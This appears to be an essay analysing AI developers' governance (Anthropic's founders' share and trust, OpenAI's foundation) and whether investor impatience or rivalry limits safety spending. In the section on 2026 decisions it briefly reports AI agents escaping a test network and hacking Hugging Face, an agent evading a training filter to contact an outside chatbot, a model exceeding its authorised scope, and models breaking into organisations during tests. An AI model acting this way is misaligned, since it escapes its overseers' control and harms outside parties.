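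Founder control allows patience. Zuckerberg has spent tens of billions of dollars on virtual reality despite complaints from many investors. But a founder can also use his votes to resist pressure for safety. Meta pushed back for years against shareholders who raised children's safety at its annual meetings, and in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve the issue, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. In this case the shareholders were more far-sighted than Zuckerberg, but they could not outvote him.

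Good intentions at the time of listing do not reliably predict a company's later conduct either. When Google went public in 2004, its founders promised to put the long term ahead of quarterly results, and its best-known principle was "Don't be evil." The Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) notes that US regulators charged the company with deceiving users about their privacy within seven years of the listing.

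### OpenAI's foundation

The OpenAI Foundation, a charity, controls OpenAI. Under terms that the attorneys general of California and Delaware accepted in October 2025, the foundation appoints and can replace the company's directors, although it owned only about a quarter of the shares at the time. The foundation's safety committee can stop the release of a model. On safety questions, directors must consider OpenAI's mission and disregard shareholders' profits.

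In principle, these terms protect safety better than founder control does, because they depend less on one person's beliefs. But formal power has failed at OpenAI. In November 2023 its non-profit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. This put at risk a deal in which many employees were about to sell shares. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days.

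The terms may not last. One critic told Fortune (2026) that if OpenAI's structure got in the way of a stock-market listing, he would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to change the terms. OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026, but Altman later signalled that it would not go ahead while safety risks were mounting, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). By November, OpenAI was reportedly considering a listing in 2027.

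### Anthropic's founders' share

Anthropic was a private company for its first five years. It published its prospectus on 26 October 2026, and its shares began trading on 19 November. Investors paid $83 a share, more than the company had first asked, and the price rose 17% on the first day, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The offering valued Anthropic at around $1.5 trillion.

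Anthropic's prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), describes five classes of shares. The public can buy only Class A shares, which carry one vote each. The seven co-founders, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela, the president, jointly hold a single Class F share. It pays them nothing but carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, however many other shares Anthropic issues.

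Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* reports that each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so any four can decide. If no majority agrees, the share's votes generally follow those of the Class A shareholders, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026).

The founders lose this power about three years after the number of them still at the company falls below three. If each has a 5% chance of leaving in any year, independently of the others, a given founder has a 60% chance of still being there in ten years, but the Class F share has about a 97% chance of still existing. A group can have a longer horizon than any of its members, as with the ruling parties in the earthquake studies. The 97% figure would be too high if the founders tended to leave together, as they did when they quit OpenAI to start Anthropic.

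Anthropic added the founders' share late. Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compares the prospectus's seven drafts and finds that the first did not include it. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported, citing two people familiar with the plan, that the share would help insulate the founders from outside shareholder pressure. Anthropic's leaders evidently thought such pressure could affect their decisions.

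The founders' small financial stake also makes safety cheaper for them. Together they own about 10% of the company, and they have pledged to give 80% of their holdings to charity. If a safety decision lowers the company's value by $10 billion, the founders lose $1 billion, but they would have kept only $200 million of that. The other shareholders lose $9 billion and cannot outvote them. But spending the company's money on something useless would cost the founders just as little, so much depends on what they care about.

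### The trust and who can overrule it

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is an independent body designed to have five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic. It owns the only Class T share, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the company's directors. Anthropic explains in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it wanted directors who could balance profit against the public benefit when its decisions have consequences far beyond the company.

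According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the trust was to choose one of five directors at first and eventually three. By October 2026 it had four of seven seats, but one of the four was vacant, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong by the pseudonymous writer loops. That left three trust-elected directors and three others, including both Amodeis. Since the chief executive could break a tie, the trust's directors could not outvote the other three if those three stayed united.

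NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust cannot dismiss Dario Amodei itself, but it can elect directors who might. His risk of losing office therefore depends mainly on the trust and hardly at all on investors. Because the trust does not manage the company or set its strategy, it could probably stop a reckless chief executive more easily than it could make a cautious one spend more on safety.

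Critics have long doubted that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has much power. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust, on terms that Anthropic had not published. Fortune reported in June 2026 that a supermajority of investors could end it. The company's charter does not give investors this power, so loops infers that it must be in the trust agreement, which is not public.

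Since the listing, insiders seem to hold the power to overrule the trust. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust with the support of the employees, who have their own class of shares with votes on a few matters. This protects the trust from impatient outside investors. But many employees became millionaires on paper when the company listed, and they could lose a lot of money if the trust delayed a profitable model. The OpenAI employees who brought Altman back had a similar financial interest.

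Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. The makeup of the board's safety and risk committee partly supports this view. Its members are the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. They may be good at overseeing risk in general, but they would have to rely on Anthropic's staff to judge whether a model might escape control.

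### What the prospectus says about giving up profit

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. It warns investors that this could lead it to delay or abandon business opportunities, even at a cost to shareholders in the near term. In a draft that Reuters saw in September, Anthropic went further, writing that its decisions might conflict with "short, medium or long-term financial interests".

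The words "long-term" matter because a patient company gives up profit now for more profit later, but patience gives it no reason to accept lower profit forever. Anthropic therefore claims the right to count losses that fall on other people, which concerns its stake as well as its time horizon. However, it does not promise to use that right, and warning investors about a decision in advance also protects a company from lawsuits over it.

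Anthropic predicted elsewhere in the draft that the market would reward safe and trustworthy AI. If the market reliably did so, even an impatient manager would invest in safety, and the founders would hardly need 50.1% of the votes. The prediction and the case for founder control are compatible if the market rewards companies for preventing embarrassing failures but not for preventing catastrophes, as the injury studies roughly suggest.

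Mowshowitz thinks the company plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety so that it sounds like a normal business. This is plausible, because investors would presumably have paid less for shares in a company that promised large sacrifices. Their eagerness to buy suggests they didn't expect any, although some may have been afraid of missing out on a leading AI company.

*Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reported that Anthropic used about 80 of the 261 main pages of its draft IPO filing to describe risks, compared with about 38 of 277 for SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI and listed in June. Founders control both companies, with control of SpaceX concentrated in Elon Musk, but the two filings gave very different amounts of space to risks.

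Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that Anthropic discusses AI's dangers only as risks to itself and its shareholders. He proposes a second document on the risks to everyone else. He also criticizes the company's reports on its public benefit for describing effort rather than results. That criticism is fair, but results are hard to report when success means that a catastrophe did not happen.

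### Figures for safety spending

Anthropic gave no amount for its safety spending in the September draft. It called the work "resource-intensive" and said it has to divide limited funds between safety, computing power and expensive staff. Earlier that month, it had said that safety work used about 6% of its computing power for AI research during a sample week in July.

Anthropic spent nearly $9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. If all of it had gone to research, 6% would have been about $540 million, which gives a rough upper limit. The real amount must be lower, since much of the computing power serves customers. The figure leaves out safety researchers' pay. A fifth of the upper limit would still be more than Britain's AI Security Institute receives in a year.

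The 6% is a company's own figure for one week, and the company decides what counts as safety work. Nearly all existing figures are like this. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, who could check the figures if they had access to the records.

Outsiders should check whether AI companies keep their safety commitments, as OpenAI's example illustrates. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it then had to a new safety team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. In May 2024 both men left and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for computing power and never gave it anything close to 20%.

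Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, its value would have shrunk quickly. Suppose a developer's computing power triples every year, as Anthropic's spending on it did in 2025. After three years, 20% of the original amount would be 0.7% of the total. A promise to spend a fixed share of each year's computing power would keep its value much better.

OpenAI was a private company under a non-profit board when it made and broke this promise. It had no quarterly forecast to meet, so freedom from earnings pressure was not enough to make it keep the promise. But it had investors and was competing with Google and Anthropic for customers.

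### Costly decisions in 2026

Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their network and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three developers later reported decisions that slowed their own work.

| Date reported (2026) | Company | Decision | Quarterly reports to shareholders? |
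|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold | No |
| 31 August | Anthropic | Halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused riskier training for several weeks | No |
| 15 September | Meta | Delayed a model in its Muse series | Yes |
| 25 September | OpenAI | Paused all other training and tool use for its most capable models | No |
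| 28 September | OpenAI | Shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No |

OpenAI described its August pauses in *Path to Astra* (September 2026). They were fairly short, as it restarted the largest training run on 28 August and began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The pause in late September was open-ended, and OpenAI promised to resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. The Press Trust of India reported that this pause followed an incident in which an agent got past a filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot.

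Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra may well have cost more, because OpenAI had planned to start selling it within weeks. Reuters reported that in internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

Anthropic announced its own measures in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), a month after disclosing that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. It also reassigned engineers, which can delay products. ETV Bharat reported that Zuckerberg attributed Meta's delay to safety and security concerns but implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

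None of these decisions came from a company whose outside shareholders could have replaced its leaders. The theory of earnings pressure predicts this, but the evidence is weak because hardly any leading American developer gives its shareholders that power. A fair test would need a developer that was fully exposed to quarterly pressure and had a similar incident.

The decisions didn't require much patience either. OpenAI and Anthropic had just caused real break-ins, and another could have led to lawsuits, new laws or lost customers within months, so even a chief executive who looked only one year ahead would have had good reason to pause. A costly delay over a danger that had not yet caused an incident would be better evidence of a long horizon.

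### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic once made such a commitment, pledging to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The pledge was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the published rules for matching safeguards to the dangers of its models. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

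This condition suggests that rivalry mattered more than impatience. Impatient investors would dislike a pause whether or not the company was ahead, because it would delay their profits. But a company worried about rivals could pause without falling behind if it had a comfortable lead. Anthropic was also private at the time, and filed for a listing about three months later.

In September, Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down, and Altman agreed. Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model ten days later. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's prospectus shows that the company will accept outside evaluators even if other companies don't, but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. The prospectus also describes using AI to build better AI as necessary to avoid losing to rivals.

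Some safety advocates think Anthropic has abandoned its principles. In the week of the listing, an open letter urged people to reject the company's "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of greater good", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic in September, joined a protest outside its headquarters and called for a ban on AI systems that improve themselves.

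Anthropic argues that it needs more powerful models to make AI safer. The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?* calls this a paradox. The argument may be partly right, since researchers can't study the faults of models that don't exist yet. But it would also justify almost any speed of development, and it would appeal equally to a company that cared only about profit.

### Impatient investors or rivalry

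Suppose five developers, each worth $1.5 trillion, contribute equally to a 10% risk of a catastrophe that would destroy them all. A safety measure that removed one developer's share would cut the risk by 2 percentage points. A perfectly patient company that counted only its own destruction would pay up to $30 billion for this, or 2% of its value. If all five adopted the measure, the risk would disappear, so each would pay up to $150 billion.

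If the catastrophe were ten years away and the companies discounted at 10% a year, each would pay up to $11 billion to act alone and up to $55 billion as part of an agreement. An impatient company with an agreement would therefore pay more than a perfectly patient one without an agreement. Rivalry would also make acting alone more expensive, because customers could move to a competitor that had not slowed down.

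Whether impatience or rivalry is the bigger obstacle depends on how far away the catastrophe is and how many developers there are. With five developers, the two obstacles are equal at about sixteen years. If the catastrophe were thirty years away, the discounting companies would pay only $7.5 billion each even with an agreement, and impatience would be the bigger obstacle. With two developers, impatience would matter more from about seven years onwards. Many of the people who run AI companies expect dangerous systems much sooner than that, so on their own forecasts, rivalry should be the main problem.

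Investors without votes can still reinforce rivalry. Anthropic had committed nearly $900 billion to computing power when it listed, according to *Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom* (2026). Spread evenly over ten years, that would be nearly $90 billion a year, while its annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $67 billion. Anthropic has to keep growing to pay these bills. It may also want to sell more shares or borrow, and both are easier when investors are happy.

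Anthropic's leaders made most of these commitments before the listing, when they had no quarterly forecasts to meet. They were competing with other developers for scarce chips, and suppliers wanted contracts that the company could not cancel. So a company can lose much of its freedom to slow down even if nobody can remove the people who run it.

However, neither impatience nor rivalry explains all of Anthropic's choices. Publishing the trust agreement or a yearly figure for safety spending would take little effort and would hardly help a competitor. A developer that said rivals prevented it from slowing down could still take steps like these, which would make it easier for outsiders to believe that it would slow down if its rivals did.

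Anthropic's listing may eventually provide a better test, because the same people still run the company but now have to publish quarterly results. If safety's share of research computing fell well below 6%, earnings pressure would be one possible reason. But the founders received their extra votes when the company went public, so a steady share could mean either that the pressure was weak or that the votes protected them from it.
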